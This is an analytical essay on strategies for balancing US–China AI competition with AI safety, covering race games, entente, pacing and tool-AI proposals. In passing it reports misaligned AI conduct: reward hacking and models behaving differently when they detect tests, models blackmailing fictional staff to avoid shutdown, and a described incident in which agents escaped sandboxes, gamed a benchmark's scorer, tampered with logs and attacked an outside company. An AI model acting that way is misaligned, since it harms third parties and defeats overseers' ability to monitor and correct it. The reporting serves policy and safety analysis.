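# Strategies that try to reconcile national competition with AI safety

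## The two risks these strategies try to balance

Two risks recur in debates about how countries should handle advanced artificial intelligence. One is that people lose control of AI systems more capable than they are. The other is that an authoritarian state gets such systems first and uses them to dominate everyone else; in American debates that state is nearly always China. People who fear losing control tend to want AI development to slow down, and people who fear Chinese dominance tend to want the United States to speed up, but each remedy makes the other risk worse. Several strategies try to address both risks, and the choice between them depends largely on a few factual questions on which well-informed people disagree.

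After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold formal discussions on AI governance. In September the leaders of several large AI companies called for slower development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explains that they did so because AI models were helping researchers build better models faster and faster while safety measures kept failing. Trump showed no interest in slowing down, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering".

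### Losing control, or losing to a rival

Engineers train an AI system largely by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals directly, and the reward is only a proxy for what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. A capable system may find ways to collect the reward that its trainers never intended, and some current systems have knowingly broken rules to do so. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so trainers cannot tell from the behaviour which goal the system has. Testing is of limited help because leading systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

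An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment could be irreversible in a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to shut the system down, so a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to gather power and resist correction even if it bore humans no ill will. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builder of a hydroelectric dam who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants.

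Nobody knows how likely this is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, and it uses 15% as a working figure.

The fear of domination also rests on the belief that AI will become very powerful, but it concerns who will control it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent, in which the American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Its technology was better but not unfathomable, and included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and night-vision sights. He argued that a lead of one to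 three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would leave projects tied to the Communist Party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes this and objects that Amodei asserts more than he shows, leaving open which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

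### Why each remedy worsens the other danger

In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that if the United States pauses AI development alone, it will end the pause where it started, except that China will have caught up. A pause can also fail to improve safety, because the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey it while the others carry on.

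A state that speeds up to win a race has reason to move people and money from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence could overpower a great power's armed forces, as racers assume, then a superintelligence that nobody controls could overpower the state that built it. An advantage that large would also probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave researchers little time to work out how to control it. Racing could also provoke war, because a nuclear-armed rival that thinks it is about to lose has a motive to attack first. Rendall and colleagues treat war as a separate danger of racing, alongside loss of control and the possibility that the racer loses.

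Not everyone agrees that there is a trade-off. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of AI safety concerns on the race is "too small to matter", so small that even its direction is uncertain. That is plausible for rules that place little burden on developers, but much less plausible for a deliberate slowdown of many months, so strategies that ask for one have to address the trade-off.

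### The two pure positions

China hawks who favor racing believe that powerful AI is coming whatever any one country does, and that the open question is who will have it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", ranking it above worries about safety or jobs (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Senator Jim Banks warned that if China wins, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026, *Exclusive*), and he has also called the contest a moral race (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). On this view, even a tiny lead matters. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave the example of a model that finds security holes. A country that is six days ahead has that time to plug its own holes,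 while a country that is six days behind gives that time to its rival (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Hawks can worry about loss of control and still favor racing, because they can argue that if American companies hold back, Chinese projects may run the same risk with less care, so slowing down would not make the world safer. They also think a lead brings leverage, and Bessent said China was willing to talk about AI because the United States is ahead.

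Safety advocates who would stop regardless of what China does place less value on winning the race. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the winner will only be the first to lose control of one. When a congressional advisory commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) that "an AGI race is a suicide race". In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he predicted that if the United States fights China in such a race, "the only winners will be machines". On this view, a government that forbids uncontrollable AI at home protects its own hold on power, and the rival government has the same reason to do so. Some people would stop even at a smaller risk, on the moral ground that extinction, unlike conquest, can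 never be reversed. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere and thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance with all of humanity.

Fewer people hold either position than the debate suggests. By November Bessent was describing a US–China dialogue on "super intelligence" (the US government's name for all AI since September), with exchanges on model testing and serious incidents but, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes, no commitment to slow down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander complains that opponents of a pause keep attacking a one-sided version that "almost nobody" wants. The activist group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China signs too, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate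 of a halt, writes that the aim is not for one country to stop and fall behind. Technology companies also have a commercial interest in the China argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have used it to press for lighter regulation, among other things. Their interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not refute it.

### A game with invented numbers

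Two reasonable governments can reach opposite conclusions from slightly different beliefs about risk. A small game shows how. All its numbers are inventions.

Two states each choose Fast or Slow. Sharing the outcome is worth 70 to each, winning alone 100, losing to the rival 10, and a catastrophe 0. If both go Slow, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, so each state's expected value is 95% of 70, or 66.5. If only one goes Fast, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both go Fast, each has an even chance of winning, so without a catastrophe the race is worth 55 to each on average. The risk of catastrophe is higher still, because neither has time for precautions. The table gives the expected values under two assumptions about how dangerous racing is.

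| | Racing less dangerous (risk 20% if one is Fast, 30% if both are) | Racing more dangerous (risk 40% if one is Fast, 50% if both are) |
|---|---|---|
| Both Slow | 66.5 each | 66.5 each |
| One Fast, one Slow | 80 for the racer, 8 for the other | 60 for the racer, 6 for the other |
| Both Fast | 38.5 each | 27.5 each |

In the less dangerous case, a state gets 80 from Fast and 66.5 from Slow if its rival goes Slow, and 38.5 from Fast and 8 from Slow if its rival goes Fast. Fast is better either way, so both states race and end up with 38.5, although both could have had 66.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to go Slow doesn't help, because whichever state makes it gains by breaking it.

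In the more dangerous case, the best reply to Slow is Slow (66.5 against 60), and the best reply to Fast is still Fast (27.5 against 6). This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who leave to chase a hare if they expect the others to. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence is one. Both states want both to go Slow, but each may go Fast if it doubts that the other will go Slow. With these numbers, a state should go Slow only if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will too.

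The switch comes at a risk of 33.5%, where a lone racer's expected payoff, 100 × (1 − risk), equals the 66.5 that each state gets when both go Slow. Below that risk, the hawk has the stronger argument unless something changes the payoffs. Above it, a deal that both sides trust would hold without any punishment for breaking it. But in the more dangerous case, a purely self-interested government would gain from stopping while its rival races only if the risk with both racing exceeded about 89%.

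The result also depends heavily on the small gap between the scores for defeat (10) and catastrophe (0), which makes defeat almost as bad as catastrophe. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It builds because it counts Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. Someone who thinks extinction far worse than defeat might score catastrophe at −100 instead. Two Slow states then expect 61.5 each, while a lone racer facing a 20% risk expects 60, and the risk above which racing alone is worse than staying Slow falls from 33.5% to about 19%.

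Real rivals are not evenly matched, and Roussel and colleagues account for this in a fuller model. They vary the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled AI and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Besides a forced race and a game of trust, they find conditions in which both states pause willingly, and others in which the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. They think the range of conditions that allow a stable pause is small now but growing, as more people come to see uncontrolled AI as dangerous.

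### How competitors choose their own level of danger

The risk of racing is a given in the game above, but in the best-known model of an AI race it results from the competitors' choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

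When none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With enmity e between teams, winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But lowering safety also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety where that formula gives 1 or more, so more teams and more enmity both mean fewer precautions. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its margin over the runner-up divided by e, so a closer race also means fewer precautions.

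The chances of disaster below follow from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger in every column of the table. Outside the table's range, they make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team seldom beats a large field. Surprisingly, the race is safest throughout the table when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When enmity is low (the bottom two rows), knowing every team's capability is less dangerous than knowing only one's own.

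That result seems to weigh against having rivals inspect each other, since showing two states that they are nearly level may push both to go faster. But the teams in this model cannot make agreements. Where states can, inspections are useful for showing whether a rival has kept its word, and in a stag hunt that knowledge lets both hold back. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, and they warn that secrecy can make the necessary trust harder to build.

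### What each strategy tries to change

In the terms of the two-state game, each strategy is an attempt to alter a particular number.

| Strategy | Number it tries to change |
|---|---|
| Entente: a coalition of democracies stays ahead and shares benefits on its terms | The even odds when both race, which it wants to tilt heavily towards the coalition; also the loser's 10, which shared benefits would raise |
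| Pacing: the leader slows down within its lead | The 20% or 40% risk of a lone leader, which it wants to cut while keeping the 100 |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM): states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance | The lone racer's 80, which it wants to push below 66.5 |
| Competing on capabilities, cooperating on safety | The risk in every cell, including the one where both race |
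| Conditional pause: each stops if the other does | The chance of going Slow alone and ending up with 8 or 6 |
| Plan A: a verified US–China agreement to build AI slowly and openly | Each side's confidence that the other is Slow, and the 5% risk that remains when both are |

Which of these attempts can succeed depends on four cruxes, disputed questions whose answers would change which strategy a person supports:

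- Time: how long does safety work need, and does the US lead provide that long?
- Dominance: does a lead in AI bring lasting power over other states?
- China's conduct: is China racing, and would it keep an agreement?
- Verification: can each side check that the other is really going slow?

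## A coalition of democracies that stays ahead (the entente strategy)

Under the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI before any authoritarian state does, keep its lead, and offer everyone else a share of the benefits on the coalition's terms. The best-known version appears in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He credited the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, which he said laid out roughly the same strategy. He did not expect AI to help democracy by default, and feared it might do the reverse, because it seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, both tools of autocrats. He therefore argued that democracies had to be ahead when powerful AI arrived, so that they could set the terms on which it was introduced.

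Parts of the plan were already familiar. The Biden administration had begun to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Transformer reports that this was partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate irreversibly. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had made the military argument earlier in 2024, and Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars*, which attacks the strategy, treats Aschenbrenner and Amodei as advocates of the same approach. In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work "very hard with allies" towards a democratic advantage in AI.

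### The steps

The coalition begins by securing its supply of chips, which no member can make alone. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, traces the most advanced chips to firms in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* urges Washington to work closely with Tokyo for this reason. But the members' interests differ. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, considers it necessary to restrict sales to China by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. But the lost revenue puts pressure on research that benefits American AI hardware. Giambertoni also thinks Europeans have legitimate reasons to question depending on the United States.

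Next, the coalition scales up quickly. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei estimated that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

Meanwhile the coalition keeps those chips, and the machines that make them, away from its rivals. Amodei thought this feasible because a buyer who can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's 2026 paper also proposes to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres abroad, and to punish unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains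 its own model on the outputs of a better one.

The coalition then uses its lead in AI to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits for countries that support the coalition's effort to promote democracy. He compares it to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. The benefits could be very large. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per head within five to ten years.

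As more countries accept, the holdouts become isolated. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries are better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain than facing a stronger opponent alone. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

So far China has seen far more restrictions than incentives. Amodei says that China should enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine, and that he only wants to keep it from military dominance. But the same chips can train a medical model or a military one, so the coalition would probably have to share AI services and keep the chips. Anthropic does not sell such services to China either. Chhabra told the Senate that since September 2025 the company had refused its models even to firms outside China that are majority-owned by Chinese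 entities. A supporter could answer that the offer belongs to a later stage, when the coalition is further ahead, but until then China has to trust that the coalition will keep its word.

### Why a short lead might last

Chip restrictions alone would not keep the coalition ahead for long. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 sequel to his first essay, Amodei wrote that the restrictions could slow China by a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. A lasting lead would need another source, and the main candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

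Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability on some scale doubles every six months and that the coalition is 12 months ahead. Its systems are then four times as capable as its rival's. If AI researchers shorten the doubling time to two months, the same 12 months contain six doublings, and the coalition's systems become 64 times as capable. But the rival is still only a year behind, and if nothing else changes, it will have the same systems a year later. For its advantage to last, the coalition must either lengthen its lead or use that year to gain something its rival cannot take back.

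Anthropic expects the lead to grow. Developing better training methods takes experiments, which need chips, so the side with more chips should also improve its methods faster. The company expects the lead to reinforce itself politically too, because a clear lead makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners, and more partners mean a larger market for their AI and more influence over the rules.

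Amodei has been more tentative. In the DeepSeek essay he called it "unclear" whether a world in which only the United States and its allies had such systems would last, but saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become durable. He did not think parity would be stable either, since China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base. In 2024 he expected AI that builds AI to matter less than people might imagine, because things other than intelligence would limit progress. But by January 2026 he thought one generation of AI might be building the next on its own within one to two years.

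### Spending the lead on safety

*Machines of Loving Grace* presents the democracies' lead in AI as protection against autocracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei admits to a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian states. He considers a halt, or even a substantial slowdown, untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. He argues instead for denying those countries chips, which would slow them down and give democracies a lead they could also use to develop AI more carefully.

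A lead over China does not by itself make American companies more careful, because their closest competitors are usually other American companies. Amodei therefore wants a common legal framework to restrain the race among companies within the democracies. He concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected even his modest proposals on chips and regulation.

Anthropic's *2028* estimates that American systems were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026 and that tighter controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that if Chinese companies were close behind, American companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would be reluctant to regulate them.

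The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this reasoning, with a complication. When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its capability lead over the runner-up, Δ, divided by enmity, e. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. Against a leader at safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by dropping to just under s − Δ, which is then roughly the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up, so overtaking is the better choice once s exceeds Δ/e.

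A wider margin lets the leader be safer, as Amodei hopes, but the leader's safety also depends on the runner-up's enmity, meaning how bad the rival thinks losing would be. With a margin of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4 if the rival's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 if the enmity is 1. A coalition that doubles both its lead and its rival's fear of losing therefore gains no safety. On this model, the carrot matters for safety as well as diplomacy because it can reduce that fear.

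It is odd, then, that none of the 2026 essay's five defences against AI-powered autocracy is an offer to share benefits with countries that join. The five are denying chips to China, arming democracies with AI, limiting what democracies may do with it at home, creating an international taboo against the worst abuses, and watching AI companies closely. The essay's tone is also darker. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as deeply worried that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong.

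Amodei still wanted the United States and its allies to achieve predominance in powerful AI and use it to contain autocracies. Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* found Amodei's essay "entirely consistent" with his earlier work. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* again appealed for political institutions to keep up with AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that cooperation in that essay still mainly means an alliance of like-minded democracies. The larger change came in September and November, when Amodei called for deliberately slowing down, but by no more than the democracies' lead allowed.

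### Tegmark's objection: the machine wins

Tegmark thinks the strategy fails even for someone who cares only about American power. His argument in *The Hopium Wars* goes roughly as follows:

1. People will probably build AGI before they know how to control it.
2. An AGI that nobody controls will, by default, take power from humans, including the people who built it.
3. If the West scales quickly, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.
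4. So whichever side finishes first, both sides lose.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Tegmark writes that much of what companies call alignment trains models not to *say* bad things and leaves open whether they *want* bad things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model combined with memory, tools and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. For the second premise, he cites Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control.

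If control is certain to fail, the conclusion follows, and the usual fear of China no longer makes sense either, because a dictator cannot conquer the world with an AI he does not control. America would then be no worse off if China finished first than if America did.

But under the first premise disaster is only probable, and risking a probable disaster can still be better than accepting a nearly certain defeat. In the previous section's invented game, a government facing a rival that would race regardless gained from stopping only when the risk with both racing exceeded about 89%. If catastrophe scores −100 instead of 0, and a lone racer still runs a 40% risk, that threshold falls to about 57%. Many people who are very worried about AI would put the risk below both figures. Tegmark answers that the rival would not race regardless, because its leaders have the same selfish reason to stop.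 This is a further premise, and the conclusion depends on it whenever the risk is high but not overwhelming.

Amodei also disputes the first premise. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he agrees that misalignment is a real risk but calls the case for its inevitability a "vague conceptual argument". He says models inherit many humanlike personas from their training text and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. Developers can then use a written constitution of values to train a model towards a good character, and check the result through interpretability, the study of what happens inside the model.

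Amodei's own evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's experiments, models told that they would be shut down sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. When researchers altered a test model internally to make it believe it was unobserved, it behaved worse. Tegmark had challenged his opponents to publish a plan for controlling AGI. Amodei describes a serious research programme and an optimistic forecast, which fall short of such a plan.

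Supporters of the entente can also argue that if the democracies held back, less cautious Chinese developers would build superintelligence first. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse by people, so they are weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers would lose control of a superintelligence, but they do suggest less caution.

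I find this reply strongest when the coalition actually uses its lead to slow down. Tegmark reads "scaling quickly" as a euphemism for racing to AGI, and a coalition that scales as fast as it can has not used any of its lead for that purpose.

 

### Tool AI as the alternative

Tegmark would have countries go "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", which people can control and use to reach specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and the AI whose potential in medicine earned a Nobel Prize. Each government would set numerical safety standards for AI, much as it already sets safety standards for drugs and aircraft, and companies would have to show that their products meet them. Tegmark notes that regulators require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour, and he wants a comparable guarantee before anyone deploys AGI. The rule would also cover development, because an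 uncontrollable AGI could do harm before its release.

Countries would not need a treaty at first, because each would adopt standards to protect itself. Later, the United States and China could align their rules and press other countries to follow. Tegmark thinks safe AGI would be worth the wait if it took another couple of decades, because tool AI could deliver nearly all the benefits in the meantime.

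An advantage of the proposal is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Its weakness is that Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable, so regulators would have to decide which systems are controllable, a problem researchers have not solved. The requirement could also rule out useful general-purpose models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, and with its help the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Nobody can offer the kind of safety guarantee for such a model that is expected of a jet engine, so a country that insisted on one would give up a powerful defence, while a rival that did not would gain a powerful weapon. Tegmark could reply that the rival would be taking the same risk of losing control, but that may not reassure a government under cyberattack.

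### Provoking the rival

Even if the control problem can be solved, trying to get ahead could drive China to race harder, or to attack before the gap becomes decisive. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures can look to another like preparation for an attack. The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other.

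China's leaders would have reason to fear for their nuclear deterrent. Amodei worries that powerful AI could locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. He is thinking of an authoritarian attacker, but a coalition with the same AI could do these things to China. He adds in a footnote that even disagreement about whether deterrents still work could be destabilising.

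Autocratic leaders would also have reason to fear for their rule. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible AI that dictators could not block and that would advise dissidents as skilfully as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. *The Adolescence of Technology* calls for democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Communist Party leader who read both essays might conclude that the Party would lose power even if it accepted the bargain. Autocrats would be most tempted to strike while the coalition's lead was growing but not yet decisive, because an attack could still succeed but its chances would be falling.

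Supporters reply that China is already racing. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the American controls. So the controls did not start the contest, although they may well have intensified it. Anthropic also thinks a close race is more dangerous than a clear lead, and it expects an "overwhelming AI advantage" to deter aggression. That could be true once the coalition has the advantage, but the objection concerns the years when it is still building it.

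The better reply is the bargain itself, because a rival that can share in the benefits has less reason to fight. But the offer is hard to make believable, because once the coalition is militarily superior, it could withdraw the benefits, and China would have given up its means of resisting. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a Toda Peace Institute response to Amodei, proposes giving the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition, with the United Nations involved. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), also looks for a security architecture that keeps enough stability among competing powers. Arrangements like these would make the promise more credible, but the coalition would have to give up some of the freedom of action it had raced to win.

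### What supporters have to assume

Supporters of the entente strategy have to believe that a lead of one or two years, or a few at most, is long enough for the safety work that matters. They also have to believe that the coalition will use the time for that work, even though companies and generals would prefer to keep the lead.

The entente strategy depends on an AI lead bringing enough lasting power that holdouts prefer the bargain to continued competition. If it does not, the coalition has little leverage over them. A Chinese lead would also be less frightening, and the case for hurrying would be much weaker.

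Supporters of the entente strategy make two assumptions about China that are in some tension. They expect it to keep racing whatever the democracies promise, yet to accept terms once it is far enough behind. Amodei describes himself as generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects the talks to achieve the most when the United States has a large advantage. The Center for American Progress (2026), by contrast, urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss loss of control and the speed of AI development at their September dialogue, without waiting for a larger US lead.

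The entente strategy depends less on verification than any strategy built on an agreement, because the coalition relies on its own strength and on restricting its rival's access to chips. The coalition still needs to know how far behind its rival is, because if it overestimates its lead, it may delay longer than its lead allows. If China did accept the bargain, someone would also have to check that it had stopped competing.

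## Slowing down while keeping the lead

A coalition that is ahead in AI can use part of its lead to be careful. This is the idea behind pacing, deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them so that safety work can keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares it to flattening a curve, with development going faster when security and society's defences are in good shape and slower when they are not. Leicht thinks a full pause, followed by a restart from a worse position, would be a blunder.

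In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed an open letter on pacing AI development. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *How to pace the US frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei published the best-known case for the idea. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had opposed the idea two days earlier, and the Chinese government dismissed the call.

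### Why slow down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. He argues that this recursive self-improvement, if unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

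METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later measured the acceleration at Amodei's company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of it to AI, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to also give them more compute (the chips and processing that train and run AI). If Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

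Amodei's other reason is an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

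The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days finding ways to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had put each agent in a separate sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain it, but about 1,200 of them used the message board between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, though people had previously believed that one or two had.

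Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about the same behaviour in more capable systems. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of them might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That time frame is his guess, and trying to beat a test is quite different from trying to seize power. But the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task to improve their score, and Amodei says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

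When an earlier open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. Supporters of the 2023 pause could answer that laws, auditors and international agreements also take years to set up, and that work on them could have started without better models.

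### Three steps, and chips kept from China

Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, a team from an outside organization such as METR with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. The supervisors who work inside some banks are a precedent. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and on its own.

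Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some forms of this are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check compliance.

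Amodei combines this with a demand to keep advanced chips from China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why chip controls matter so much to the plan. Suppose China is nine months behind and both countries progress at the same speed until American companies slow to two-thirds of their former speed. China catches up after 27 months, by which time the Americans have made 18 months' worth of progress. They have gained nine months for safety work, equal to the lead they gave up. Slowing more gently would spread those nine months over a longer period without adding to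 them. But if chip controls also hold China to 80% of its former speed, it needs 67.5 months to catch up, and the Americans gain 22.5 months.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The extra year or two he hopes for would use up or exceed that lead unless China slowed as well.

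### Five principles for a law

Part 2, published on 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the detail. The five principles are:

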